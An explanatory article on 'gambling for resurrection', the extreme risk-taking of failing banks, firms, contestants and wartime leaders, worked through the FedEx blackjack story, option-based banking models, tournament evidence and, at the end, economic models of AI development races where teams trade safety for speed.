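# Gambling for resurrection: extreme risk-taking by banks, firms and leaders who expect to lose

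## What is gambling for resurrection?

Gambling for resurrection means taking a large risk, often one that loses on average, because only a big win can prevent failure. Economists use the term mostly for banks. A bank close to collapse may make loans that a healthy bank would refuse, because its owners keep the gains if the loans pay off and other people cover most of the losses if they don't. Economists have also used the idea to explain how ordinary companies behave near bankruptcy, and political scientists to explain why some leaders prolong a losing war.

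### The FedEx story

The best-known example is a small one from Federal Express, the American overnight delivery company now called FedEx, which Fred Smith founded in 1971. Roger Frock, its general manager in the early years, writes in his history of the company, *Changing How the World Does Business* (2006), that regular service began on April 17, 1973, with 25 cities, 185 packages and no money left. Airports threatened to impound planes over unpaid landing fees, and one pilot paid the fees with a personal credit card so that he could take off. In May the defence contractor General Dynamics guaranteed a four-month bank loan of $23.7 million in return for an option to take control of the company. The loan let Federal Express take delivery of the rest of its aircraft, but hundreds of other suppliers were still waiting to be paid.

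The oil companies were the least patient, and every Monday they wanted payment in advance for the week's jet fuel. On a Friday in mid-July the checking account held about $5,000, and the fuel would cost $24,000. Frock went home to Connecticut for the weekend, and on Monday the balance was nearly $32,000. Smith explained that a meeting with the General Dynamics board had gone badly, so he had flown to Las Vegas and won $27,000. Frock asked how he could have taken the last $5,000. Smith shrugged and replied, "Without the funds for the fuel companies, we couldn't have flown anyway."

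Frock saw the bank balance before and after the weekend, and the sums agree, since $5,000 plus winnings of $27,000 makes $32,000. But he did not see the casino. Smith told him about the gambling, and Frock published the story more than thirty years later. Smith stood by it in public. He told Entrepreneur magazine that the money was not "decisive" but "an omen" of better times, a remark repeated in Fox Business' *How Fred Smith rescued FedEx from bankruptcy by playing blackjack*. The blog Priceonomics points out that only Smith knew the full details and that no journalist checked them at the time. A long 1978 profile in Memphis Magazine describes postdated paychecks and pilots buying fuel on their own credit cards, but its account of those months does not mention a trip to Las Vegas. Later retellings add little evidence. For example, an obituary, FreightWaves' *Fred Smith, FedEx founder and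 parcel industry pioneer, dies at 80*, credits the story to a biography.

The dates are also uncertain. Frock puts the trip in July 1973, three months before the Arab oil embargo drove up the price of jet fuel. Fox Business reports that rising fuel costs had already put the company millions of dollars in debt before the trip, and that Smith raised another $11 million after his win. Memphis Magazine dates that $11 million to 1974. Frock's date is probably more reliable because he was in the office on the Monday in question, but the evidence for the trip itself is still Smith's word.

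By Frock's account, the blackjack winnings paid for only one more week. In September Federal Express was, in his words, "essentially bankrupt", and managers asked employees to hold off cashing their paychecks. The rescue came on November 13, when investors put in $24.5 million and banks lent another $27.5 million. The story survives because Smith won, since a founder who lost his company's last $5,000 at a casino would be unlikely to feature in business histories.

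If Smith had played a perfectly fair game until he had either $24,000 or nothing, his chance of reaching $24,000 would have been 5 in 24, or about 21%, because a fair game leaves a player, on average, with what he brought, in this case $5,000. Blackjack normally favours the house, so his real chance was somewhat lower. For a company with a secure future, a bet that fails about four times in five and loses money on average would be foolish. Smith's position was different because he reasoned that the planes would be grounded on Monday morning whether he had $5,000 or nothing.

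### Three conditions

A risk counts as gambling for resurrection when three things are true together:

- Failure is near unless the actor's fortunes change.
- A big win would avert the failure.
- The actor bears little of the extra loss if the bet fails.

A company usually avoids dangerous bets because losing one could wipe out years of expected profit. A company that expects to close next week has only a week of business to lose, so it no longer has this reason for caution.

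Such an actor may ignore good investments because even their best outcome is too small to save him. A safe 5% return on Smith's $5,000 would have been excellent by ordinary standards but useless to him, since $5,250 buys too little fuel. He needed a bet with a large possible win, even if its average return was poor. If the shortfall is so large that no available bet could cover it, this motive for gambling disappears.

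The condition about losses covers only the extra losses that the gamble adds. Memphis Magazine reports that Smith had invested nearly all of his fortune of roughly $4 million in Federal Express. Priceonomics takes this stake as evidence that the trip was not callous, because he was risking his own money and career along with everyone else's. That is a fair judgement of his character, but the stake does not change the incentive. If the company folded, he would lose his investment whether or not he had gone to Las Vegas. Losing at the tables would have left $5,000 less for the people Federal Express owed, chiefly its suppliers and banks. That was almost nothing next to a loan of $23.7 million, so the trip is a mild case. When a bank gambles, the added loss can be very large.

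Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, describe the banking version of the argument in similar terms. Shareholders gain if the risks pay off, while bondholders and taxpayers pay if they fail. They define the strategy as making risky bets when a bank is "insolvent or near insolvent". They also find that American banks in distress mostly reduced their risks, so the three conditions should be read as describing a temptation that people may or may not give in to.

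### Balance sheets and who pays

An imaginary bank can illustrate most of the finance terms that the argument about banks depends on. Suppose the bank has made loans worth $100 million, which are its assets. It raised $95 million of the money from depositors, who can ask for it back, so that sum is its **debt**. The remaining $5 million belongs to the owners and is their **equity**, which is assets minus debt. Equity of 5% of assets is low but realistic. In the data of Ben-David and colleagues, the median American bank had equity of 8.3% of its assets in 1985–1994 and 10.1% in 2005–2014, and a bank at 5% would have been among the weakest tenth in either period.

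Changes in the value of the loans affect the owners first, so borrowing magnifies both their gains and their losses. If the loans rise by 3%, to $103 million, equity goes from $5 million to $8 million, a gain of 60%. If they fall by 3%, equity drops to $2 million.

Now suppose that some borrowers stop paying and the loans are worth only $92 million. The bank owes $95 million, so it is **insolvent**: its debts exceed the value of its assets. It may still have plenty of cash, because most depositors leave their money in the bank on any given day. Federal Express had the opposite problem in July 1973. It didn't have enough cash to pay Monday's fuel bill, whatever its aircraft and network might have been worth to a buyer. Economists call a shortage of cash illiquidity, to distinguish it from insolvency.

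The difference matters because it determines how long the actor has to gamble. A company without cash must find some within days or stop. An insolvent bank with cash can keep making new loans for months or years if nobody closes it. Outsiders may also struggle to tell the two problems apart, because a bank that asks for help with a temporary shortage of cash may be unable ever to repay. Ben-David and colleagues quote Freixas, Rochet and Parigi (2004), who treat this difficulty as well acknowledged in banking.

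**Limited liability** is the rule that owners can lose what they invested in a firm but need not pay its remaining debts. When the imaginary bank's loans fall to $92 million, the owners lose their $5 million but do not owe the missing $3 million. If the loans fall by another $10 million, the owners lose nothing more, and if the loans recover to $100 million, they get their $5 million back. Once the bank is insolvent, its owners therefore gain from a large enough recovery and are indifferent to further decline. The bank may then engage in what economists call risk-shifting, in which a firm raises its risk so that owners gain from good outcomes while creditors or insurers bear the bad ones.

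Ordinary lenders can protect themselves against this by charging more, demanding collateral or refusing to lend. Bank depositors mostly do not bother, because of **deposit insurance**, a government-backed promise to repay them, up to a legal limit, if their bank fails. A saver with $10,000 in a failed bank gets $10,000 back, and the insurer takes the loss. The promise stops frightened savers from all withdrawing at once and bringing down sound banks, but it also gives them little reason to ask what a bank is doing with their money. An insolvent bank can therefore go on attracting deposits long after an insolvent shop or airline would have run out of willing lenders.

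**Variance** measures how widely the possible results of a choice are spread around their average. A gift of $10 and a coin toss that pays either $20 or nothing are both worth $10 on average, but the toss has a higher variance. Most people would take the gift, but someone stranded at night who needs $20 for the last bus home would do better with the toss. A bet can have a high variance without having a low average, or the reverse. An actor who gambles for resurrection wants high variance and will accept a lower average to get it.

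### What the gamble looks like

The most direct way for a bank to gamble is to buy **riskier assets**, for example by moving money from home loans to speculative property. Koudstaal and van Wijnbergen (2012), one of the papers that Ben-David and colleagues review, found that banks whose share price had fallen sharply tended to make their portfolios riskier.

A troubled bank can also increase the size of its bet through **rapid growth on borrowed money**. It offers depositors a higher interest rate than its competitors and lends out the new funds quickly, hoping that profits on the new business will cover the losses on the old. Dewatripont and Tirole (2012), quoted by Ben-David and colleagues, describe how such banks attract depositors who count on the authorities to support them.

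**Refusing to recognise a loss** can be a form of gambling, even though it looks like inaction. A lender whose customer cannot repay may grant a new loan to cover the old one, so that no default appears in the accounts. The lender is in effect betting that the customer will recover, and each new loan increases the bet. Baldursson and Portes (2013) documented how Icelandic banks refinanced loans to their own owners and other big borrowers after the financial turmoil of August 2007, about a year before those banks collapsed.

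An individual employee can do something similar by **hiding a position**. A trader whose investment has lost money may keep it out of the firm's records and wait for the price to recover, because a manager who knew of the loss would probably close the position at once. Hiding a position is usually a crime, while the other forms can be legal and may even look like patience or ambition.

The forms often occur together. A bank that keeps lending to customers who cannot repay needs cash, and fast growth in deposits provides it.

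### What it is not

Ordinary bold investment may be as risky as gambling for resurrection, but the investor expects a good return on average and bears the loss if it goes wrong. Looting means taking money out of a firm that the looter expects to leave bankrupt, so the looter does not need it to recover. Loss-chasing means raising one's bets after losses in the hope of breaking even, and people do it even when all the money at stake is their own.

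The line between gambling for resurrection and bold investment can be blurred, especially in startups. Founders are often advised to try high-variance strategies if their company is on course to run out of money, but not to stake a profitable company even on favourable odds. As with gambling for resurrection, the case for taking the risk is that failure is near and the company needs a big win. Whether the two amount to the same thing depends on who bears the losses. Suppliers with overdue invoices usually haven't agreed to the gamble, but investors who bought shares knowing the odds have, and many of them spread their money over several companies because they expect some to fail.

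All of these cases involve a firm that may go bankrupt, and the theory developed around creditors and insurers. It is less clear whether the pattern extends to leaders who face defeat in a race. The head of an AI company might believe that a rival is about to gain a permanent lead. Even if the company were solvent or rich, its leader could regard second place as a kind of failure, see a dangerous shortcut as the only way to avoid it, and expect the public to bear most of the harm if the shortcut went wrong. All three conditions would then hold. But a bank's owners have nothing left to protect once their equity is gone, whereas the leader of a company that comes second may keep a fortune, a reputation and a business worth running.

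## Why would a failing bank choose a bet that loses money on average?

A bank's owners receive whatever remains after the bank has paid its debts. Because of limited liability, this amount cannot fall below zero, so their payoff is either assets minus debts or zero, whichever is larger. A bet that lowers the average value of the assets can still raise the owners' average payoff, because they lose nothing more once the assets are worth less than the debts.

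Suppose a bank owes $100 million. It can make a bet that has a 20% chance of adding $30 million to its assets and an 80% chance of losing $15 million. The bet loses $6 million on average, because the expected gain is $6 million (0.2 × $30 million) and the expected loss is $12 million (0.8 × $15 million). If the bank waits instead, its assets keep their present value until its debts fall due.

Suppose a bank owes its creditors 100 and has assets worth 95. If it waits, the creditors get 95 and the owners get nothing. If it bets, the assets have a 20% chance of rising to 125 and an 80% chance of falling to 80. The owners then get 25 or nothing, which averages 5, and the creditors get 100 or 80, which averages 84. If the assets were worth 110 instead, the owners would refuse the same bet, because they would already have 10 and betting would give them 40 or nothing, which averages only 8.

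| Assets before the choice | Owners, if the bank waits | Owners, if it bets | Creditors, if the bank waits | Creditors, if it bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0 | 5 | 95 | 84 |
| 105 | 5 | 7 | 100 | 92 |
| 110 | 10 | 8 | 100 | 96 |

The middle row shows that owners can want the bet even when their bank is solvent. With these odds, they prefer it whenever the bank's assets are worth between 70 and 107.5. Above 107.5 they have too much of their own money to lose, and below 70 even a win would leave the bank unable to pay its debts.

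Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, describe the owners' gain from such a bet as the wealth transferred from creditors minus the fall in the firm's total value. At assets of 95, the creditors lose 11, the firm's total value falls by 6, and the owners gain the remaining 5. Jensen and Meckling compare the owners' position to playing poker with money borrowed at a fixed interest rate while risking only a very small stake of one's own.

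### Equity and deposit insurance as options

A **call option** is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at a fixed price. Jensen and Meckling describe the shareholders of an indebted firm as holding a call option on its assets. When the debt falls due, they can in effect buy the assets from the creditors by paying what the firm owes. If the firm owes 100 and its assets are worth 125, the shareholders pay the 100 and keep 25. If the assets are worth only 80, they don't pay, and the creditors take the assets.

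Deposit insurance works like a **put option**, which is a right to sell at a fixed price. McCulloch (1978), in *Interest Rate Risk and Capital Adequacy for Traditional Banks and Financial Intermediaries*, explains that owners whose bank is worth less than it owes will prefer to abandon it and let the insurer pay the depositors. If the bank's assets are worth 80 and it owes depositors 100, this is like selling the assets to the insurer for 100. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used this equivalence to calculate the value of the insurance with Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's formula for pricing options.

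The two descriptions fit together, because

max(assets − debts, 0) = assets − debts + max(debts − assets, 0).

The right-hand side describes owners who hold the assets, owe the debts in full and own a put that covers any shortfall. At assets of 95, the put is worth 5 if the bank waits, which cancels the shortfall. If the bank bets, the put pays 20 with probability 0.8, so it is worth 16 on average. The owners gain 11 on the put and lose 6 on the assets. If all the debts are insured deposits, the entire 11 comes from the insurer.

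An option becomes more valuable when variance rises, because its holder collects more in good outcomes and pays nothing extra in bad ones. An insurer could charge riskier banks more, but Li (1991), in *Optimal Bank Portfolio Choice Under Fixed-Rate Deposit Insurance*, points out that a flat premium is too low for banks that take high risks and too high for the others.

On its own, the option argument implies more gambling than actually occurs. If a win added 60 instead of 30, the bet would be fair, and the owners of the bank with assets of 110 would average 14 by betting and 10 by waiting, so they too would bet. Milne and Whalley (1998), in *Bank Capital and Risk-Taking*, object that in the basic model every bank seeks as much risk as possible, however much capital it holds. Real shareholders, they point out, only rarely gamble with depositors' money, so something must restrain them.

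### What a bank loses when it closes

The usual explanation is franchise value, which some economists call charter value: the future profits that the owners lose if the bank closes. Li lists several sources for it, including market power over depositors, better information than competitors have, and reputation. If the franchise of the bank with assets of 110 is worth F, waiting gives the owners 10 + F. The fair bet gives them 0.2 × (70 + F) on average, because they lose both the franchise and their equity four times in five. They refuse even the fair bet if F is greater than 5.

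An insolvent bank can protect its franchise by waiting only if it has some chance of recovering without the bet. Call that chance q. Property prices might rise, for example, or borrowers might start paying again. Return to the bank with assets of 95 and the original bet, and let q be 0.3. A quiet recovery would leave the owners with equity of 5, whereas a won bet would leave them with 25. Suppose also that the bet takes the place of the quiet recovery, so that a bank that bets survives only if it wins. The owners' average payoffs are then:

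- waiting: 0.3 × (5 + F) = 1.5 + 0.3F
- betting: 0.2 × (25 + F) = 5 + 0.2F

The two are equal when 0.1F = 3.5, so the owners are indifferent at F = 35. They bet for the larger prize if the franchise is worth less than that, and wait if it is worth more, because waiting gives them a better chance of staying in business.

The threshold is sensitive to q, the chance of a quiet recovery. If q were 0.4, a franchise worth 15 would be enough to make the owners wait. At 0.25 it would have to be worth 75, and at 0.2 or below no franchise value would be enough. Then a valuable franchise makes the gamble more attractive, because the bet offers at least as good a chance of keeping it. Li proves a similar result for a bank that can hold only risky securities or safe bonds that earn no more than it pays on deposits. The bonds can never make an insolvent bank solvent, so it takes the riskiest position available,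 whatever its franchise is worth. Franchise value therefore restrains a failing bank only if its owners believe it might recover without gambling.

### Why the choice jumps

In these models, a weakening bank usually switches from taking as little risk as possible to taking as much as possible, rather than increasing its risk gradually. Marcus (1984) observed in *Deregulation and bank financial policy* that the fear of losing a valuable charter can lead a bank to extreme caution as well as to extreme risk.

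Suppose the bank with assets of 105 can make the original bet at any fraction of its full size. Up to one third of full size, a loss is at most 5, which the owners' equity can absorb, so the bank is certain to survive. But the bet loses money on average, so the owners' average payoff falls from 5 + F with no bet to 3 + F at one third. Beyond that point a loss closes the bank, and the owners are paid only when the bet wins. A bigger bet wins more, so their average payoff then rises with the size of the bet, reaching 7 + 0.2F at full size. A medium-sized bet is never best, because it risks the franchise for a smaller gain than the full bet offers. The owners choose no bet if F is above 2.5 and the whole bet if it is below.

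Li's proof for solvent banks is very similar. *Banking market structure and financial stability* (Gan, 2004) gives another short proof, for a bank whose current profits have been wiped out by a shock. It shows that each step towards risk or towards safety strengthens the incentive to take another in the same direction. Gan also tests the prediction on savings institutions in Texas and finds support for it.

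The jump can also depend on how much capital a bank has left. Milne and Whalley model a bank that faces inspections at random times and closes if an inspector finds its capital below a required minimum. The bank takes as little risk as it can while its capital is above the minimum, to protect its future profits, but as much as it can once its capital falls below, because the next inspection would close it. A bank that is moderately short of capital therefore takes less risk than one that is critically short, even if the two have the same long-term prospects.

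In another version of Li's model, the bank can change its investments at any time before a scheduled audit. It takes the greatest possible risk at first, then switches to safe assets as the audit approaches if it is solvent by then. With annual audits, risky assets with 10% annual volatility, and a charter worth 10% of deposits, the gambling phase lasts about three and a half months. If the charter is worth 5% of deposits, the phase lasts about ten months.

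Real banks cannot move between extremes so easily. Gan notes that a bank's ability to change its risk depends on how quickly it can sell assets or raise new money. Many banks may also be far from the point where they would want to switch. In a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Park and Peristiani estimated the level of risk at which the insurance put becomes worth more to shareholders than the charter. They concluded that in 1986–92, a period of serious trouble in American banking, the incentive to take risks was confined mainly to a small fraction of institutions.

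### Competition and capital rules

Franchise value depends on future profits, so anything that reduces those profits weakens the restraint. Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz (2000), in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*, built a model around this idea. In each period, banks compete for deposits by offering interest and then choose between two investments. The prudent one has the higher average return. The gamble pays more if it succeeds, but if it fails the bank cannot repay its depositors and the regulator closes it. A bank invests prudently as long as

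extra profit from gambling this period ≤ probability that the gamble fails × present value of the lost franchise.

When competition forces banks to pay depositors higher interest, they earn less from prudent lending, so the franchise on the right side of this condition shrinks. The extra profit on the left side grows, because a gambler pays the higher interest only if the gamble succeeds. Hellmann and colleagues prove that if competition is strong enough and regulators impose no rules, the only equilibrium in which all banks act alike is one where they hold no capital and gamble.

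In the worked example, suppose the bank can expect profits of 4 a year indefinitely and its owners discount the future at 10% a year. Its franchise is then worth 40, which is above the threshold of 35, so the owners wait even when the bank is insolvent. Now suppose that competitors force the bank to pay one percentage point more on its deposits of 100. Annual profit falls to 3 and the franchise is worth 30, which is below the threshold, so the owners of the insolvent bank choose the bet.

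Gambling can also spread through the deposit market. A bank that intends to gamble expects to earn more on each extra deposit than a prudent bank does, so it will offer a higher rate. This draws savers away from prudent banks, which must either match the rate and earn less or lose deposits.

The standard remedy is a **capital requirement**, a rule that the owners must fund a minimum share of the bank with their own money. In the model this has two opposite effects. It makes owners more careful because they bear more of the loss from a failed gamble, which is why the bank with assets of 110 refuses a bet that the bank with 105 accepts. But it also reduces profit, because investors in bank shares require a higher return than the bank earns by lending the money out. The franchise is then worth less, so owners have less to lose if the bank fails. If the owners have to hold another 10 of capital,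 and it costs them 5 percentage points a year more than it earns, annual profit falls by 0.5 and the franchise loses 5 of its value.

Which effect is larger depends on how much the owners care about the future. Hellmann and colleagues show that for sufficiently farsighted banks the damage to the franchise is larger, so a higher capital requirement increases the incentive to gamble. For more short-sighted banks the requirement reduces that incentive, though at a higher cost than necessary. They argue that adding a ceiling on deposit rates would let regulators require less capital, because the ceiling protects future profits and stops gambling banks from outbidding others for deposits. They concede that such ceilings worked badly in the United States in the 1970s, when inflation rose above the permitted rate and savers moved their money elsewhere.

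The regulator in this model closes every insolvent bank at the end of the period, so the banks that gamble are solvent ones with too little to lose, and they are not gambling for resurrection in the strict sense. The link between franchise value and caution carries over to insolvent banks only if they have a chance of recovering without gambling. The evidence on the link is mixed. Hellmann and colleagues cite Keeley (1990), who connected stronger competition to lower franchise values and more bank failures in the United States during the 1980s, but Gan describes the studies that followed as inconclusive, partly because franchise value is hard to measure.

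### Why depositors do not stop the bet

Suppose the bank with assets of 110 needs to borrow 100 from uninsured lenders, and they expect it to bet. They will get only 95 back if the bet fails, so for them to break even, the bank must promise them 120 if it succeeds: 0.2 × 120 + 0.8 × 95 = 100. The owners would then average 0.2 × (140 − 120) = 4, compared with the 10 they would have had if the lenders had trusted them to wait, so the owners bear the bet's full average loss of 6.

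Jensen and Meckling's main point about debt is that lenders who foresee the gamble charge the firm more, so its owners have an interest in finding a credible way to rule it out. For instance, they can accept contract terms that restrict dividends or further borrowing. But no contract can cover every decision, and a high interest rate can itself lead owners to gamble. A bank that has assets of 110 and must repay 120 is already insolvent, so its owners have nothing to lose by betting.

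Once the assets have fallen to 95, no interest rate will make lending to the bank worthwhile. The assets are worth 95 if the bank waits and 89 on average if it bets, so even lenders who took everything could not expect to recover 100. Lenders who understand this will refuse to renew their loans, and the bank will run out of cash before it can gamble for long.

Insured depositors receive 100 in every case, so they have no reason to withdraw their money. Milne and Whalley note that they also have no reason to ask for a return that compensates for the risk.

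Gambling would not necessarily disappear if governments withdrew their guarantees. Hellmann and colleagues report that their main results also hold without deposit insurance. *Liquidation, Bailout, and Bail-In* (Lambrecht and Tse, 2023) compares banks that expect a government rescue with banks that expect liquidation. In its model, unprotected lenders charge more when a bank borrows heavily or makes loans that would collapse in a crash, while guaranteed debt stays at the safe rate. Banks that expect a rescue therefore borrow and lend the most, and they are the most likely to become insolvent. But the deepest losses occur under liquidation, where insiders who have accepted some risk of insolvency choose the loans most exposed to a crash. They do so because they lose everything if the bank becomes insolvent, however large the shortfall.

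### Owners and managers

So far we have assumed that the owners decide, but in most large banks salaried managers do. Suppose the manager of the bank with assets of 95 owns no shares and cares only about keeping the job. If waiting has a 30% chance of saving the job through a quiet recovery and the bet has a 20% chance, the manager prefers to wait. Owners with no franchise to protect would prefer the bet, which gives them 5 on average, compared with 1.5 from waiting.

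Jensen and Meckling expected this conflict. They noted that if creditors can dismiss managers after a bankruptcy, managers who are well paid, have skills specific to the firm or would struggle to find other work may avoid risks that the shareholders want. Lambrecht and Tse also find that personal caution greatly reduces risk-taking. In their model, insiders may accept a risk of insolvency if they value each doubling of their income at least as much as the one before. Even moderate caution is enough to make insiders value each doubling less than the one before, and those insiders avoid the risk altogether.

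That result depends on the strong assumption that cautious insiders regard receiving nothing as infinitely bad. It also describes people deciding whether to endanger a sound bank. Once a bank is insolvent and can't recover without a risky bet, a manager who wants to keep their job has the same reason to bet as the owners, because a 20% chance of keeping it is better than none.

Managers can also have their own reasons to gamble. Gan cites Gorton and Rosen's (1995) argument that bad managers may take excessive risks to convince shareholders that they are good, especially when the whole industry is doing poorly. Bonuses and shareholdings bring managers' interests closer to the owners', although managers with personal wealth invested in the bank may become more cautious. The option argument therefore applies most directly where the people who run a bank also own much of it. Gan notes that this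 was more common among American savings institutions than among commercial banks.

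## Does a deadline or a winner-take-all race create the same incentive?

A bank's owners gamble because limited liability stops their payoff from falling below zero. Debt is the usual source of such a floor, but a deadline or a winner-take-all race can also create one. Someone who needs a fixed sum by Friday may have no use for half of it, and a competitor may gain no more from second place than from last, so some losses make no difference to either of them.

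### Bold play

Suppose a gambler has $25, needs $100, and can make even-money bets that she wins 45% of the time. Under **bold play** she always stakes everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. She stakes $25 and, if she wins, stakes $50, so she reaches $100 with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. If she bets $1 at a time instead, her chance of reaching $100 is about 3 in 10 million.

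The difference comes from how much she bets in total, because she loses an average of 10 cents on every dollar bet. With bold play she bets $47.50 on average and so loses $4.75 on average. Betting one dollar at a time, she bets about $250 before going broke, which is enough to lose nearly all of her $25. In a fair game, bet size would not matter, and she would reach $100 a quarter of the time either way.

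The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that no strategy beats bold play when the odds are unfavourable. *Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* cites their theorem along with a later one, which shows that betting one unit at a time is best when the odds are favourable. If the gambler won 55% of her bets, one-dollar stakes would take her to $100 more than 99% of the time, compared with 30% for bold play. But she would need about 740 bets on average. If she had time for only two, she would have to stake everything. A deadline can therefore force someone to gamble even when the odds favour her and she could have succeeded slowly.

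This gambler has no creditors and risks only her own money, but she behaves like the owners of an insolvent bank because $25 is useless to her unless it becomes $100. If she had another good use for the $25, bold play might be a mistake. In a contest, the equivalent is the **loser's payoff**, which is what a contestant still has after losing without having gambled.

### Ten points behind

Suppose a contestant expects to finish 10 points behind her rival, and the actual margin follows a bell curve around that average. With a careful plan that has a standard deviation of 5 points, she must do two standard deviations better than average to win, and her chance is 2.3%. With a risky plan that has the same average but a standard deviation of 20 points, she must do only half a standard deviation better, and her chance is 31%. Her rival has the opposite incentive, because a wider spread makes the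 leader more likely to lose.

If the plans differed in no other way, she would choose the risky one however comfortable second place was. The loser's payoff matters only when the gamble could also cost her that. Suppose the risky plan has a 30% chance of ruining her, regardless of how the contest would otherwise have gone. Let victory be worth 100 to her, ruin 0, and an ordinary defeat L. Her average payoffs are:

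- careful plan: 2.3 + 0.977L
- risky plan: 0.7 × (30.9 + 0.691L) = 21.6 + 0.484L

The two are equal when L is about 39. She gambles if defeat would leave her with less than that and plays safe if it would leave her with more. The loser's payoff thus has the same effect as the franchise value that can make an insolvent bank's owners wait. The threshold falls as the plan's chance of ruin rises, from about 72 at 10% to about 21 at 50%.

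The size of the gap matters too. In the table below, the chance of ruin stays at 30%.

| Points behind | Chance of winning, careful plan | Chance of winning, risky plan | Gamble if the loser's payoff is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34% | 32% | never |
| 5 | 16% | 28% | 29 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 22% | 39 |
| 20 | 0.003% | 11% | 27 |
| 40 | almost 0 | 1.6% | 5 |

Contestants who are moderately behind are the most tempted to gamble. Those only slightly behind have a good chance without gambling, while those hopelessly behind gain so little from it that even a modest consolation prize is worth protecting.

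All of this assumes that if she is ruined, she loses only what she had at stake. If ruin also meant prison, for example, and she valued that outcome at −65 instead of 0, she would refuse the gamble even if defeat left her with nothing. Harm to other people affects her choice only if she cares about them or expects a penalty for it.

### Do people who are behind take more risk?

Investors move money into the mutual funds with the best annual returns faster than they leave the worst, so a manager who is behind in June has more to gain from a good second half than to lose from a bad one. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), by Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks, compared the volatility of monthly returns before and after the middle of the year at 334 growth-oriented American funds from 1976 to 1991. It found that mid-year losers increased their volatility more than mid-year winners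 did.

Later work weakened this result. Jeffrey Busse, in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2001), repeated the comparison with daily returns and found no such difference. He attributed the earlier finding to errors in estimating volatility from a few monthly figures. Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele then argued in a 2009 paper that managers who were behind reduced their risk relative to the leaders when dismissal was the stronger concern, and increased it when pay was. The same conflict between salaried managers and owners appears in banks, because a manager who can still keep the job with mediocre results has something to lose by gambling.

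Weightlifting allows a cleaner measurement because athletes must announce the weight they intend to lift before each attempt, so researchers can observe the risk an athlete chose separately from the result. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that risk-taking follows an inverted U, with the most risk taken by competitors just behind the leaders and less at both ends of the ranking. In an earlier version of the study, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, risk-taking peaks at about sixth place, and athletes ranked below that make safer choices. This pattern resembles the last column of the table. A lifter near the bottom is unlikely to win a medal with any weight he could plausibly lift, and three failures in a row at either of the two lifts leave him with no total.

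*Leading effect, risk taking, and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* used a natural experiment in which professional teams started the second stage from unequal positions. The data did not support even the basic theoretical prediction that teams with nothing to lose would take more risk. The field studies show that being behind sometimes increases risk-taking, but they give no reason to expect the competitors furthest behind to take the most risk.

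### Leaders who prolong a losing war

George Downs and David Rocke applied the banking idea to war in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (1994). They treat citizens as an employer and the head of government as an employee who knows more about the war than the citizens do. Citizens can see how the war went but cannot tell whether the leader's decisions were sensible given the information available at the time. They therefore judge by results and remove leaders who fail.

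In this setting, removal from office is also the worst penalty citizens can impose. Suppose a president expects to lose office if the country accepts defeat now. If the president fights on for another year and then loses, the penalty is the same, but an unlikely victory would keep the president in office. All three conditions for gambling for resurrection hold even though there is no debt, and soldiers and taxpayers bear the extra losses. So although the threat of removal discourages a leader from starting a reckless war, it can encourage the same leader to keep fighting a war that is being lost.

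In this argument, the incentive to gamble depends partly on the loser's payoff. A leader who could make peace and retire with some honour has less reason to gamble than one who would lose everything by settling. The argument is theoretical, so it doesn't establish how many wars leaders have prolonged as a gamble. A president may also fight on out of sincere optimism.

### Taking a different path from the leader

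Contestants in a research race can change their risk by choosing the same line of research as a rival or a different one, even if neither line is dangerous. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two laboratories with fixed budgets that must each choose between two lines of research. They succeed or fail together if they choose the same line, and their results are independent if they choose different ones. In the model, a laboratory far enough ahead wants to imitate its rival, whereas the one behind wants to do something different.

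For example, suppose one line of research succeeds 50% of the time and the other 40%. A laggard that follows the leader down the better line can never catch up, because the gap never changes. If it takes the worse line, it gains a step on the leader with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% and falls another step behind with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. The gap grows on average, but the laggard has a chance of closing it. Cabral compares this to a sailing race in which the leader copies the other boat's moves so that both get the same wind.

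The result holds only if the two lines of research are almost equally promising. If one is much better, both laboratories pursue it, and the laggard takes no extra risk. Cabral also doubts that the conclusion would extend easily to three or more competitors.

In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson, 2004), players choose how much risk to take, which affects how widely the gap between them fluctuates but not which way it drifts on average. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under some conditions both take risks while the race is still close, so a dominant player emerges quickly. Neither model includes a chance of ruin, which is why a player very far behind keeps gambling in theory while the weightlifters at the bottom of the ranking do not.

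### When safety is the price of speed

Models of AI races add a danger that all the contestants share. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

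Who takes the risk depends on what the teams know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level.
- If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams cut safety more. With two teams and maximum enmity, a team with capability 1 chooses safety of 0.5, and a team with capability 0.4 chooses 0.2. But the stronger team still wins, so the weaker team's recklessness never causes the disaster.
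- If every team knows every capability, the leader takes the risk. It reduces its safety just far enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by trying to overtake it.

In the last case, a leader with an advantage of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 if losing is as bad as a disaster, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If losers keep half the value of winning, the leader chooses 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Raising the loser's payoff makes the race safer here, even though the runner-up never gambles, because it weakens the threat the leader is responding to.

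A race can become dangerous even when no player is behind. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that all players start level and choose how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition that follows, but everyone suffers a catastrophe if the least careful player crosses an unknown threshold. A player who is more careful than the least careful rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, because the danger depends only on the least careful player. All players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends on whoever values winning most.

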